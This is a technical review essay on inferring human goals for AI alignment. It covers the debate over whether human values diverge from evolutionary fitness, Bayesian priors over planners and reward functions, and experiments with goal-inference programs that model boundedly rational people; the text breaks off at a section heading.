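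In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky explains how people came to be this way. Early animals, like the forager in the previous section, could not foresee their offspring, so selection favoured brains that found fatty food rewarding in itself. When human ancestors later became able to plan far ahead, they used this ability to get more of what they already found rewarding. Yudkowsky thinks a planner with fitness as its only goal is possible in principle. It could know that fatty food usually helps fitness and stop eating it once it didn't. But natural selection works by small changes to existing brains, and adding planning to the old rewards was a far smaller change than replacing them with one explicit goal.

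This account fits the evidence on sex, sweeteners and donation well, but it can easily become a just-so story, because almost any modern behaviour that lowers fitness could be explained as a response to some ancestral cue. Kaplan's theory is more useful than most because it specifies the goals in advance and predicts what parents will give up to achieve them.

### The dispute over how far human goals depart from evolution's

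Writers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend, often use human evolution as a precedent. They agree that people don't try to maximise fitness, but disagree about how large a departure this is.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that the gap between people's goals and evolutionary fitness is large and was hard to predict. Selection favoured a taste for sugar, salt and fat because these once came with energy and nutrients. People now eat ice cream, which their ancestors never ate, and sweeten drinks with sucralose, which supplies no energy. Someone who knew only that selection favours the spread of genes could not have predicted either. Sucralose is the better example, because ice cream is full of fat and sugar, and an observer who knew what early humans liked to eat might have come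 close to guessing it.

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, doubts that we should look to evolution to learn what people value. He argues that selection shaped people's capacity to learn and the experiences they find rewarding, and that individuals then acquired their values by learning during their lives. Once an observer knows how a person learns, what they find rewarding and what has happened to them, knowing their evolutionary history adds nothing. For example, an observer can predict without a theory of fitness that someone who grew up fond of dogs will probably want there to be dogs in the future.

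Pope adds that selection could not have made people value fitness, because it can only favour traits that vary. No early human had the concept of inclusive fitness, so none could value it more than others did. Yudkowsky's *Thou Art Godshatter* also notes that nobody had an explicit concept of inclusive fitness before the twentieth century. Pope, unlike Yudkowsky, concludes that the fact that people don't value fitness is weak evidence about how well selection instils the goals it can favour.

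There is some evidence that it instils those fairly well. In a 2023 essay, Pope and Nora Belrose, another AI researcher, pointed out that nearly everyone develops certain motives, including empathy for friends, love for their children and a desire for revenge when someone harms them. The same goals therefore appear in people with very different experiences. This is in slight tension with Pope's emphasis on learning, since evolutionary history is most informative about motives that appear in almost every culture.

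Kaj Sotala, who writes about AI and psychology, objects to calling fitness evolution's goal. He argues that selection favours particular traits in particular environments, such as liking sex or caring for infants, and that fitness only measures how strongly it favours them. The philosophical paper *Concepts of fitness and selection* supports this reading. It argues that, under each of four definitions, fitness measures the intensity of selection, so biologists can state the basic theory of evolution without mentioning fitness. On Sotala's view, people who use contraception have not abandoned evolution's goal, because they still want most of what selection led their ancestors to want.

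Eli Tyre argued in 2024 that evolution had been surprisingly good at getting people to pursue social status. The data on the Swedish families are consistent with this, though records of schooling and income can't show why parents had few children.

The difficulty with Sotala's view is that whether people's goals match the traits selection favoured depends on how broadly one describes those traits. Someone who drinks sucralose has exactly the goal that selection favoured if that was a liking for sweetness, but not if it was a liking for ripe fruit. We cannot tell which description is right from the behaviour of ancestral foragers, because they had few sweet things other than fruit and honey and so would have acted in much the same way under either.

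Jacob Cannell, another writer on AI, goes further and argues that humans are a great success by evolution's measure, the spread of their genes. The human population has grown from perhaps a few million or fewer to more than eight billion. He argues that this growth would be hard to explain if people's goals had departed far from fitness.

But this kind of growth is weak evidence of what people want. The forager in the previous section left as many offspring as possible while wanting only food. Humans multiplied because they wanted food, safety and healthy children and became very good at getting them. Growth may also be ending. According to Qazinform, Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick expect the population to peak at about nine billion around 2056, nearly three decades earlier than the United Nations projects.

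Cannell's measure also differs from the one many biologists use. *Thoughts on Evo-Bio Math and Mesa-Optimization*, a forum post on the same debate, notes that they usually take selection to act on *relative* fitness, an individual's share of the species' descendants. If everyone has twice as many children, the population grows but nobody's share changes. By this measure, neither a population of eight billion nor falling birth rates are evidence of success or failure. But as birth rates fall, each child adds more to a parent's share. A woman with two children has 40% of the average number where the average is five, and about 150% where it is 1.34. Someone who wanted a larger share could now get it with fewer children than almost anyone in history would have needed, but few people try.

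| How one describes evolution's objective | How well human behaviour matches it |
|---|---|
| Each person tries to leave as many copies of their genes as possible | Badly: people use contraception, and few men seek to donate sperm |
| The number of humans grows | Very well until now, though births may already be too few to sustain it |
| Each person increases their share of the next generation's genes | Badly for most people, who pass up cheap ways to do it |
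| People want the things that selection led their ancestors to want | Well, if one describes those things broadly enough |

A system that infers goals needs to know what guides people's choices, and it can't learn that from the size of the population or anyone's share of its genes. The idea that people want what selection led their ancestors to want is more useful, because it suggests that most people care about children, status and good food. But it doesn't specify how much of one they would give up for another. A couple with one child and two careers may love children and value status just as much as a couple with five children, but have to give up more for each extra child.

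## Building the prior and computing which goals are probable

Since people don't pursue fitness, a system that observes them has to treat both their goals and the way they plan as unknown. It starts with a probability for each planner and each reward function, then revises these probabilities based on what a person does.

### Bayes' rule for planners and goals

Let $b$ be the observed behaviour. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each planner-reward pair:

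$$P(p, R \mid b) \;\propto\; P(b \mid p, R)\; P(p)\; P(R)$$

The first term on the right is the probability that someone with planner $p$ and reward function $R$ would behave this way. $P(p)$ is the planner prior, and $P(R)$ is a separate prior on goals. The system finds the probability of a goal by adding up the probabilities of all the pairs that contain it.

Multiplying the two priors assumes that people's goals are independent of how they plan. This can't be exactly right, because selection may have given people tastes in food that make up for poor judgement about what to eat. But assuming independence lets a modeller examine the assumptions about planning and the assumptions about goals separately.

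Researchers often put a prior on goals but assume only one planner. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025), for example, starts with probabilities for a person's goals and for the state of the world, then infers the person's goals and beliefs from their actions. Everyone in the model plans the same way, by estimating the most efficient route to the goal and following it with Boltzmann errors.

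The evolutionary proposal would consider many planners and favour those that do well within their limits. One way to write such a prior is

$$S(p) = \mathbb{E}_{R \sim G}\;\mathbb{E}_{E \sim D}\big[\,V_R(p, E) - C(p, E)\,\big], \qquad P(p) \propto e^{\kappa S(p)}$$

Here $G$ is a range of goals with their weights, $D$ is the environment distribution, and $V_R(p,E)$ is how much the planner $p$ achieves in environment $E$ when its goal is $R$, on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). $C$ is the penalty for thinking, and $\kappa$ sets how strongly the prior favours good planners. At $\kappa = 0$, the prior treats all planners alike.

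### How the planner prior treats degenerate pairs

The driver chooses the river road on clear evenings and the highway on rainy ones. In this example, the two kinds of evening are equally common, and $G$ contains four goals, one for each combination of preferred roads in clear and rainy weather. The preferred road is worth 1 and the other 0. The table leaves out the cost of thinking.

| Planner | Average value per evening | Prior probability relative to the greedy planner, with κ = 10 |
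|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1 | 1 |
| Indifferent | 0.5 | 1/148 |
| Anti-greedy | 0 | 1/22,000 |

The indifferent planner follows its fixed list whatever the goal, so it is right only half the time. It could still do better than working out the better road if the effort of doing so outweighed half of what the driver stood to gain. A driver who compares the roads once a season and otherwise acts from habit scores much better, because her goal influences the comparison.

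The anti-greedy planner scores low because it reliably gets the worst result for every goal in the range. This low score removes an ambiguity that simplicity could not. Scoring planners by how well they achieve goals is a normative assumption, since no behaviour could show that people are better at getting what they want than at avoiding it.

A planner's score must be averaged over many goals. If a modeller judged each planner only by the goal in its own pair, the indifferent planner paired with a reward of zero everywhere would never make a mistake. If $G$ contained only fitness, a planner that ignored its goal and followed a list of fitness-raising actions would also get a perfect score.

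However, rare faults barely change an average. Suppose a planner does well except on one evening in 1,000, when it picks the worst option for its goal. Its score falls by 0.001 and its prior probability by only 1%. With this prior alone, a system that sees someone brake hard and avoid a crash has almost no reason to think that they wanted to avoid it. Penalising planners with longer descriptions would make such exceptions less probable, but it would also make the many biases that real people have less probable. A safer choice is to consider only planners with a few adjustable settings, such as how far they look ahead.

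### Why goals need a prior of their own

The greedy planner scores well, and the driver's behaviour fits it perfectly if her reward function gives 1 to whatever she does. A modeller might add goals to $G$ that require patience, since the greedy planner considers only immediate rewards. This would lower the greedy planner's score, but the reward function would still explain her behaviour, because a far-sighted planner with the same reward function would act the same way. Whichever road she takes today, she can still collect 1 every later evening by doing what she would do anyway, so only today's reward affects her choice.

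This explanation can also fit the driver's choices better than a sensible one. Suppose she prefers the river road but misses the turning on two evenings out of 20, and the system assumes that people follow their plans 90% of the time. A reward function under which she wanted the highway on those two evenings makes each of those two choices nine times as probable (90% rather than 10%), so it makes her choices over the 20 evenings 81 times as probable.

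A penalty on complicated goals can cancel that advantage. Picking out one evening from 20 takes more than four bits, so each exception in the reward function lowers its prior by a factor of about 20 if each bit halves the probability. Systematic mistakes are harder to deal with. If she misses the turning every Friday because she is tired, adding "except on Fridays" to the reward function covers every miss, and after ten Fridays its probability relative to an explanation by random slips has risen by a factor of about 3.5 billion. A planner that gets tired at the end of the week would explain the Fridays equally well, so the system has to choose between an odd taste and an ordinary weakness on grounds other than her behaviour.

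Armstrong and Mindermann considered penalising complexity in the planner alone or in the reward function alone. The first fails because the greedy pair has a very simple planner, and the second fails because the indifferent pair has the simplest possible goal. Combining the two kinds of prior works better, because the score counts against the indifferent planner and the penalty on complex goals counts against a reward for doing exactly what was done. Sensible goals may remain probable despite that penalty because, as Armstrong and Mindermann note, a reward function usually describes a task much more briefly than a policy does.

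*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) applies a similar idea to a triangle moving among four coloured balloons on a grid. The program assigns a prior probability of one half to each of two kinds of explanation. The triangle may be an agent that wants one of the balloons and makes mistakes at an unknown rate, or it may be a device whose next move depends only on its last move and what is in front of it. There are about $10^{14}$ possible sets of rules for such a device.

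Suppose the triangle makes ten moves, each the only best move towards the red balloon and each in a combination of circumstances it has not met before. The red balloon has a prior of 1/4 among the goals. If it is the goal, averaging over all error rates gives the ten moves a probability of 1/11, so the agent explanation gives them a probability of at least 1/44. The device explanation gives each move a probability of 1/4, and all ten together about one in a million. The moves are therefore about 24,000 times more probable under the agent explanation. They are so improbable under the device explanation because it spreads its probability over so many possible fixed lists.

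With only four goals, the program can't infer that the triangle simply wanted to make the moves it made. Orseau and colleagues warn that a richer set of goals could make everything look like an agent when the prior on devices also penalises running time. They suggest doubling the penalty for the length of a goal. A goal that takes 20 bits to describe would then have a prior of about one in a trillion instead of one in a million.

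The same rule would also penalise real human goals that take a long time to describe. A prior on goals therefore has to represent what people are likely to want, as well as how briefly each goal can be stated. The assumption that people want fitness would have specified what they are likely to want. It would have ruled out wanting to take the highway on Fridays for its own sake, along with every other goal that consists only of doing what one already does. Anyone who drops the assumption needs another way to specify which goals are likely.

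### An example with two prizes

A visitor to a fair may take one prize. A mug is by the gate, and a lamp is at the far end, where finding it takes a long search. He takes the mug.

Suppose the system gives the two preferences equal prior probability, and gives short-sighted planning a prior of 0.7 and far-sighted planning a prior of 0.3. If he plans short-sightedly, he doesn't look far enough ahead to consider the lamp, so he plans to take the mug whatever he prefers. If he plans far-sightedly, he plans to take the prize he prefers. Either way, he follows his plan with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the other prize. If $\kappa$ is 10, these priors mean that short-sighted planning scores about 0.085 higher, because the thinking it saves is worth slightly more on average than the prizes it misses.

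If he prefers the mug, he takes it with probability 0.9. If he prefers the lamp, he takes the mug with probability $0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.66$. The probability that he prefers the lamp is therefore

$$\frac{0.66}{0.66 + 0.9} \approx 42\%$$

A system that assumed far-sighted planning would put it at only 10%.

Now someone places both prizes on a table in front of him, and he chooses the lamp. He doesn't need to search, so either planner would choose the prize he prefers. The probability that he prefers the lamp rises to 87%. For the system that assumed far-sighted planning, the probability is 50%, because one of his two choices must have been a slip and either is equally likely to be the one.

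| Preferred prize | Planning | Before any choice | After he takes the mug | After he also takes the lamp in plain view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | Short-sighted | 35% | 40% | 9% |
| Mug | Far-sighted | 15% | 17% | 4% |
| Lamp | Short-sighted | 35% | 40% | 83% |
| Lamp | Far-sighted | 15% | 2% | 4% |

The system also raises its probability that he plans short-sightedly from 70% to 92%, which will help it interpret his next choice.

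Repetition makes the difference larger, as it did with the driver's four slow evenings. If he takes the mug on four visits, a system that assumes far-sighted planning gives odds of 6,561 to 1 that he prefers the mug, while a system that uses the planner prior still gives a probability of about 41% that he prefers the lamp.

The planner prior could never make the lamp the likelier preference on the basis of the first choice. Even if the system were certain that he was short-sighted, the probability would stay at 50%, because a short-sighted person would take the mug whichever object he preferred. The prior only keeps the system from treating a choice that required planning as stronger evidence than it is. The evidence for the lamp comes from the choice that didn't require planning.

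Even that evidence depends on assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann make this point about Alice, the poker player who may want to win Bob's money or to charm him. An observer could learn which by watching her play when she knows his cards, but only because people already assume a great deal about how others act on what they know. Similarly, the visitor's choice at the table shows a preference only if the prior gives little weight to planners that pick the worse prize when both are in view.

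The example leaves out another explanation. The visitor may prefer the lamp, but by less than he dislikes a long search. This fits both choices exactly as well as short-sightedness does. Under either explanation he would be glad if someone brought him the lamp, but only a short-sighted visitor would benefit from advice to go and look for it.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) describes a method for separating preferences from mental costs without any priors. The method compares a person's choices in two or more environments with different rewards, and uses a set of linear inequalities to test whether some combination of preferences and a cost of attention could have produced all the choices. But it assumes that the person makes the best choice given that cost, so it can't identify someone who gives too little attention by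 their own standards.

### Goals from a list

In both the balloon and prize examples, the modeller wrote out the possible goals. This works when the alternatives are obvious, but a goal missing from the list has a prior of zero, and no observed behaviour can raise it. Suppose the list for the driver contains scenery, time and money, but she values half an hour alone. The system will infer that she likes the scenery and assign that goal a higher probability after each evening's drive.

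People also change their minds, so Orseau and colleagues give the triangle a probability of $1/(t+1)$ of switching to a different balloon at step $t$. A path that heads for one balloon and then another can still look like an agent's, as long as the switches are rare.

*Rational Inverse Reasoning* notes that Bayesian methods usually consider only a fixed set of goals or simple symbolic ones. It instead uses open-ended computer programs, which can describe subgoals, the order of steps and limits on distances or angles. This makes it less likely that the true goal is missing. But a language that can express any goal can also express "do exactly what the person did", so a prior is still necessary.

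Neuroscience might supply a more principled list. *Mammalian Value Systems* (Sarma and Hay, 2016) proposes that human values consist of the values mammals share, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural change. An AI system would start from the mammalian values and learn the rest by observation. *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (2018) lists seven systems of emotion and motivation that mammals share: play, panic or grief, fear, rage, seeking, lust and care.

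Sarma and Hay argue that a system with a better starting point would need fewer examples and so do less harm while learning. They imagine a household robot that knows the family pet is nutritious but not that the family loves it. Suppose each observation is nine times as probable under the true goal as under any other. A system that initially gives the true goal a probability of 1 in 1,000 needs five observations to become 95% sure of it, while one that starts at 1 in 7 needs three.

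This benefit is modest, and a poor prior only delays learning when the goals lead to different behaviour. When two planner-reward pairs predict the same behaviour, only the prior can favour one over the other, however much behaviour is observed. Seven broad drives help little in that case. The driver's detour could come from the seeking drive if she likes to explore, or from the care drive if it takes her past her mother's house.

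The underlying science is also unsettled. *AI Safety and Reproducibility* (2017), which defends the same approach, acknowledges major controversies in the relevant fields. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) suggests inferring the brain's *loss functions*, the quantities that its learning tends to reduce, and using them without copying human biases. But people may not want what their brain's learning tends to produce, such as a bad habit.

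### Planners that people tune for themselves

People may plan reasonably well for their own goals because they learn to, regardless of what evolution favoured. Lieder found in experiments that people gradually learn which mental strategies best balance speed and accuracy. According to his model, they learn to predict how well each strategy will work and choose accordingly. Since they learn from the results of their own decisions, a modeller could score planners by people's own rewards rather than by fitness.

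This would explain why people plan sensibly to earn points in a laboratory. It could also reduce errors that there is no selection pressure to correct. For example, an animal that learns from how much it enjoys its meals could correct false beliefs about food even where its tastes already compensate for those beliefs.

Learning needs feedback, however, and people get little of it on choices they make once or twice in a lifetime, such as a career or a pension. Even with practice, people are not fully resource-rational. Lieder estimated that human decisions were on average at most 88% as resource-rational as they could be. He also built an automated tutor that gave people feedback on how they planned. These people improved more than those who practised without feedback, and the improvement carried over to harder problems, so ordinary experience had evidently not taught them all they could learn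 about planning.

If people tune their planners to their own goals, planners and goals are also no longer independent. The prior becomes $P(R)\,P(p \mid R)$, where the second factor favours planners that do well for that goal. This brings back some of the degenerate pairs, because a fixed list that suits the driver's goal now counts as a well-learned habit, and if her goal is to do what she does, every fixed list suits it. Lifetime learning can therefore replace fitness as the objective for scoring planners, but it can't supply the prior on goals.

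In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, the AI researcher Alex Turner (2022) gives a reason to think that learning must account for goals as well. Turner argues that genes can specify a detector for simple features of a cute face, because the nerve cells from the eye are in predictable places. But a concept such as death or family forms through learning, in a different set of brain cells in each person. Genes could not connect a circuit to the right cells, so they could not make people fear death through a circuit that detects thoughts of it.

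Turner also considers whether a concept might form in roughly the same place in everyone's brain. He points out that people born blind care about others, even though their brains are organised so differently that a circuit wired to the usual location of the concept of a person would miss it. He puts the chance that genes can directly access several such concepts at about 3%.

Turner applies the argument to biases too. Genes could not detect that someone has already spent money on a failing project, he argues, so they could not contain an instruction to keep going. If he is right, such biases result from experience combined with simpler inherited mechanisms. A planner prior should then describe how people learn, and a list of biases that each suited some ancestral environment would add little to it.

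Several replies to Turner describe ways around the obstacle. Genes already regulated hunger and other bodily states long before complex brains evolved, so they could attach goals to those signals, and the brain could then learn which objects affect them. Genes could also build a crude detector that guides learning at the right age. Some young birds, for example, attach themselves to the first large moving thing they see, which is usually their mother but sometimes a human.

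In *The heritability of human values*, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objects that genes build eyes and spines without first locating finished ones, and that values run in families partly for genetic reasons. Quintin Pope, who developed the theory with Turner, answered that they had never denied genetic influence and were asking how a fixed circuit could connect to a concept the brain hasn't learned yet. Heritability can't settle this question because it measures how much of the variation between people comes from genetic differences, so a goal that everyone inherited in the same form would have a heritability of zero.

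The neuroscience writer Steven Byrnes estimated in the same discussion that describing the brain's inborn reward system might take thousands of lines of code, while describing everything an adult likes would take millions or billions. This suggests putting the prior on the inborn rewards, which might be a small enough part to study, and then inferring adult goals by modelling what the person has lived through. But a system that first observes the driver at 40 has no record of her life, and without one it can't use the prior to infer much about whether she likes rivers.

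### Evolutionary psychology as a guide to goals and errors

In *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, Dearnaley proposes a more direct substitute. He defines human values as the preferences about outcomes that humans evolved to have, such as liking flowers, fairness and warm weather. A prior built on this definition would give a low probability to a reward for taking the highway on Fridays, because nothing in human evolution would have produced a taste for it.

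Dearnaley acknowledges that these preferences don't rank every outcome. They clearly count against killing everyone and in favour of fairness, but many reward functions fit them equally well, and societies differ in how they balance individual freedom against the good of the group. As a prior, the theory would therefore rule out strange goals but leave many ordinary ones, and observed behaviour would be needed to choose between them. He also describes much of the present field as "plausible just-so-hypotheses", which makes it a weak basis for confident probabilities.

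The theory is also supposed to explain when people make errors. Evolutionary psychologists call it *mismatch* when a preference that suited ancestral conditions does harm in modern ones, as when a taste for sugar and fat leads to diabetes. But if a preference counts as an error whenever it lowers fitness, using contraception is a much clearer error than eating ice cream, and Armstrong and Mindermann's objection applies again. Dearnaley avoids this conclusion by having AI systems ask what people would choose if they knew more and thought longer. This is reasonable, but the standard for errors then comes from people's considered judgement, and evolution only helps to predict where the errors will be.

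One commenter objected that human values conflict and include a desire for power, and that values derived from evolution would favour one's own tribe over everyone else. Dearnaley replied that his definition covers only what the great majority of people agree on. The tribal objection is less serious for inferring goals, because an accurate system should infer that a person favours their own group if they do. Whether the system should help them act on that preference is a separate question.

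The philosophers Dale and Saad (2024) address that matter in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*. A *debunking argument* is an attempt to undermine a belief by showing that it came from a process unconnected with the truth. If you learned that someone had given you a pill to make you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, you would no longer have good reason to believe it, although it might still be true. Some philosophers argue that natural selection works like the pill, because it gave people values that helped them reproduce, whether or not those values were right.

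Global versions of the argument target all moral values, while local versions target only some, such as the desire for retribution or the preference for one's own species. Dale and Saad consider the global versions the least plausible, but they think even unsound arguments of this kind matter because people or AI systems may change their values in response.

Debunking a goal does not make it less likely that someone has it. Evidence that selection favoured loyalty to one's group makes it more likely that the driver is loyal to hers, even though a debunker would use the same evidence to argue that her loyalty is unjustified. A system could therefore use evolutionary psychology in its prior on goals and still not know which goals deserve its help. The debunking argument affects the inference only if the driver would give up her loyalty on learning where it came from. The system would then need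 a normative assumption to decide whether her goal is the loyalty she has now or the view she would come to hold.

Dale and Saad doubt that inverse reinforcement learning can solve this problem. A system might learn people's values correctly and then abandon them when it encountered a debunking argument. Its designers would need many examples of good reasoning about such arguments to teach it to respond well, and experts disagree about what good reasoning would be. Dale and Saad therefore prefer systems that change their values too little rather than too much, and that people can correct. In their example, a system rightly learns to discount prejudice against other species because that prejudice grew out of tribal feeling. It might then also discount people's special concern for their friends and families, which may have grown out of the same feeling.

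## What goal-inference systems with limited planners have achieved

Several research groups have built programs that combine a limited planner with Bayes' rule to infer the reasons for someone's behaviour. The designers either wrote the planner's limits by hand or fitted them to the behaviour. None derived them from an ancestral environment, or from any range of environments wider than the task itself. Some programs had to recover a goal, while others only had to predict the next action or estimate the limits of someone whose goal the designers had supplied.

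### Recovering goals with limits written by hand

The program that Evans and colleagues applied to the trips past the donut shop has two built-in limits, false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting. Each restaurant gives one reward on arrival and another a step later, and a reward $d$ steps away counts for $1/(1+kd)$ of its full value.

Suppose $k$ is 1, a donut is worth 10 on arrival and −6 a step later, and a meal at the vegetarian cafe is worth 5 on arrival and 5 a step later. A man five steps from the donut shop and seven from the cafe values the donut at $10/6 - 6/7 = 0.81$ and the cafe at $5/8 + 5/9 = 1.18$, so he sets out for the cafe. When he reaches the door of the donut shop, the cafe is still two steps away. He now values the donut at $10 - 6/2 = 7$ and the cafe at only $5/3 + 5/4 = 2.9$, so he goes into the donut shop. A *naive* planner does not foresee this change of mind, while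 a *sophisticated* planner does and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

The program considers many combinations of rewards, beliefs, impatience and random error, treats them as equally likely at first, and computes how probable the observed path is under each. From the longer route, it infers that the man valued the cafe enough not to go straight for a donut, but not enough to overcome his impatience when he passed the donut shop.

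Evans and colleagues drew the paths themselves, so there was no true preference to recover. They instead compared the program's conclusions with people's. When 71 people who knew nothing about the man explained one of two paths, their three most likely kinds of explanation matched the program's. False beliefs and simple preferences ranked above temptation, which fits the paths only if the rewards fall within a narrow range. Another 120 people, who had seen evidence that he preferred the cafe and knew that his beliefs were accurate, rated temptation highest. These results support the program as an account of how people judge one another, but they are weaker evidence that the judgements are correct.

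People also start acting before they have a complete plan. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, model someone who does the following:

1. Draw a search budget at random, which is the number of situations to consider. The settings that the researchers chose give an average of 38.
2. Search from the present situation, usually looking first at options that seem close to the goal.
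3. When the budget runs out, follow the partial plan found so far.
4. Search again when the plan ends or something unexpected happens.

The observing program runs several copies of this planner for each possible goal. After every move, it gives more weight to the copies whose plans predicted the move and discards the least successful ones. A copy searches again only when its plan runs out. A conventional observer first computes the best action in every situation for every goal.

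One test uses a maze with locked doors, keys that work only once, and three gems. A simulated player spends its first key on a door that brings it nearer to the blue gem, without realising that it needed to collect two more keys first. This makes the gem unreachable, but the program still correctly infers that it was the player's goal.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the program with an observer that assumes Boltzmann-rational players. The table shows how often each observer ranked the true goal first after seeing three quarters of the moves. The last column is for a Boltzmann observer that received the full paths in advance, so it could focus on the relevant situations.

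| Task | Possible goals | Limited search | Boltzmann | Boltzmann with paths in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a taxi passenger to a destination | 3 | 67% | 92% | 86% |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74% | 33% | 80% |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 91% | 56% | 96% |
| Attacks on computer servers | 20 | 87% | 5% | 100% |

The ordinary Boltzmann observer did no better than guessing in the gem and server tasks because it could not finish its calculations. The server task has about $10^{30}$ possible situations. When given the paths in advance, the Boltzmann observer beat the limited-search program in every task, although it was behind in three of the four at the halfway point. So much of the limited-search program's advantage is speed. In the gem maze, it took under a second per move on average, compared with more than two and a half minutes for the ordinary Boltzmann observer. The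 simulated players who made mistakes also planned exactly as the limited-search program assumes, which should have helped it.

The results with people are more encouraging, but they come from only eight participants, who watched ten paths through the gem maze and guessed the goal as each path unfolded. Their guesses correlated at 0.89 with those of the limited-search program and at 0.51 with those of the Boltzmann observer that had the paths in advance. When the player turned back on one path to fetch another key, the Boltzmann observer kept favouring the wrong gem because it treats undoing a move as an ordinary slip.

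Five other people acted as players. After three quarters of the moves, the program identified their goals in 79% of the gem mazes and 73% of the word puzzles, where guessing would give 33% and 20%. This is one of the few tests of whether such a program can recover the known goals of real people. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give no comparable figures for a Boltzmann observer, so the test does not show that modelling limited search helped. The program also needs a roughly accurate model of how a player searches. Its accuracy in the word puzzle fell from 87% to 43% when simulated players used a much cruder guide than the one built into the program.

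Someone can also plan well for a situation they misunderstand, like a driver who doesn't know about a faster road. Rane, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, call a person's simplified picture of a task a *construal*. They simulated walkers in mazes whose blocks contain openings. Some walkers know they can pass through the openings, and others treat every block as solid. An observer tries to infer which of two goals, pink or yellow, a walker prefers by applying Bayes' rule to both the reward and the construal.

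The hard case is a walker who prefers pink but does not understand the openings. In two of three mazes, the only way to the pink goal is through an opening, so this walker goes to yellow twice and to pink once. An observer that infers only the reward becomes confident that the walker prefers yellow. An observer that also considers the walker's construal of the maze infers pink, because two of the three choices are weak evidence of preference if the walker saw no way to the pink goal.

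Of 100 people who watched the same walks, 70% chose pink in the hard case, and at least 98% answered correctly in each of the other cases. People's judgements correlated at 0.97 with those of the observer that accounts for construals and at 0.76 with those of the reward-only observer. Each correlation comes from only four scenarios, so these figures are less precise than they look.

Rane and colleagues also give an upper bound on how much an observer can lose by ignoring the construal:

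$$\text{loss} \le \frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\max_{s,a}\big\lVert T(\cdot \mid s,a) - \tilde T(\cdot \mid s,a)\big\rVert_1$$

Here $T$ describes what each action really does, $\tilde T$ what the walker thinks it does, $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, and $\gamma$ is the share of a reward's value that remains after one step of delay. The last factor is 2 if the walker mistakes an opening for a wall. In that case, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between −1 and 1, the bound is 180, but the values of any two policies can differ by at most 20. The formula therefore gives no useful limit here, and the mazes are better evidence that the loss occurs.

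### Fitting the amount of thinking

Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, treat the amount of thinking as unknown and estimate it along with the goal. Each person, or group of similar people, has a probability for each computational budget $\beta$. The probability of an action is then

$$P(a \mid s) = \sum_{\beta} P(\beta)\,\pi(a \mid s; R, \beta)$$

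where $\pi(a \mid s; R, \beta)$ is the probability that a planner with reward function $R$ takes action $a$ if it stops after $\beta$ steps of thinking. A fitting procedure looks for the rewards and the budget probabilities that make the observed actions most probable.

Jacob and colleagues compute this sum without running the planner separately for every budget. They use *anytime algorithms*, which can stop at any moment and give an answer based on the work done so far. A single 20-step run therefore covers every smaller budget, and the program records which action the planner would have chosen after each step. Separate runs for every budget from 1 to 20 would take 210 steps in total.

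Suppose the planner favours left after one to four steps of thinking and right after five or more. If a person goes left, it becomes more probable that they thought for four steps or fewer. If the same person goes right at another junction, where one step is enough to see that right is better, the choice is equally likely for any number of steps. A Boltzmann model cannot draw this distinction, because its choice probabilities depend on how much better the best action is but not on how hard it is to find.

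Jacob and colleagues first tried the budget model on mazes with five exits, each with its own reward. They simulated walkers who looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead and judged anything further away by a rough rule based on distance. In new positions, the budget model predicted 44% of the walkers' actions, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model. It also inferred almost perfectly how far ahead each walker looked. The Boltzmann model fitted nearly the same error rate to the walker who looked one step ahead as to the one who looked 20.

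The walkers planned exactly as the budget model assumes, so the maze results show only that the method works when its assumptions are true. Jacob and colleagues suggest that the remaining prediction errors come entirely from mistakes about the rewards at the exits, but they don't measure those mistakes. Doing so would have been more useful for goal inference than measuring prediction errors.

Their second test used 46,994 rounds of a game between human players. A speaker sees three patches of colour and describes one so that a listener can pick it out. A literal speaker calls a purple patch "purple" even when another patch is also purple. A speaker who considers how the listener will interpret this may say "blue" instead. The budget is the number of times the players reason about each other in this way. The program must infer from the description which patch the speaker meant. The game records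 the correct patch, so researchers can check the program's answer.

The third test was chess, where the goal of winning is known and the program only had to predict the next move. Jacob and colleagues trained a neural network on about 6 million human moves to suggest moves and evaluate positions. They then used about 75,000 moves to estimate how many positions players consider before moving. The rival model for chess, which is not a Boltzmann model, keeps the amount of search fixed and fits how far players rely on their first impression of a move.

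| Test | Budget model | Rival model | No search or reasoning about the other player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze: next action | 44% | 20% | 5% |
| Colour game, players grouped by skill: intended patch | 84.0% | 83.9% | 83.3% |
| Colour game, rounds grouped by difficulty: intended patch | 82.7% | 83.5% | 83.3% |
| Chess, players grouped by rating: next move | 44.17% | 43.77% | 42.06% |
| Chess, games grouped by time limit: next move | 44.15% | 43.61% | 42.06% |

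The budget model's large advantage in the maze almost disappears with people. When Jacob and colleagues grouped rounds of the colour game by difficulty, the budget model did worse than a model that assumes everyone speaks literally. They tested on about a tenth of the rounds, so a difference of 0.1 percentage points is about five rounds and a difference of 0.8 is about 38. In chess, the budget model was consistently ahead, but by at most slightly more than half a percentage point.

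The estimated budgets are more informative than the accuracy scores. In chess, they rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time available, although the fitting procedure did not require this. In the colour game, the weakest pairs of players looked like entirely literal speakers, and the stronger ones looked like a mixture of literal speakers and speakers who thought about the listener. A system could use these estimates to decide who needs a hint, even if they hardly improve its predictions.

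### Estimating the limits of someone whose goal is known

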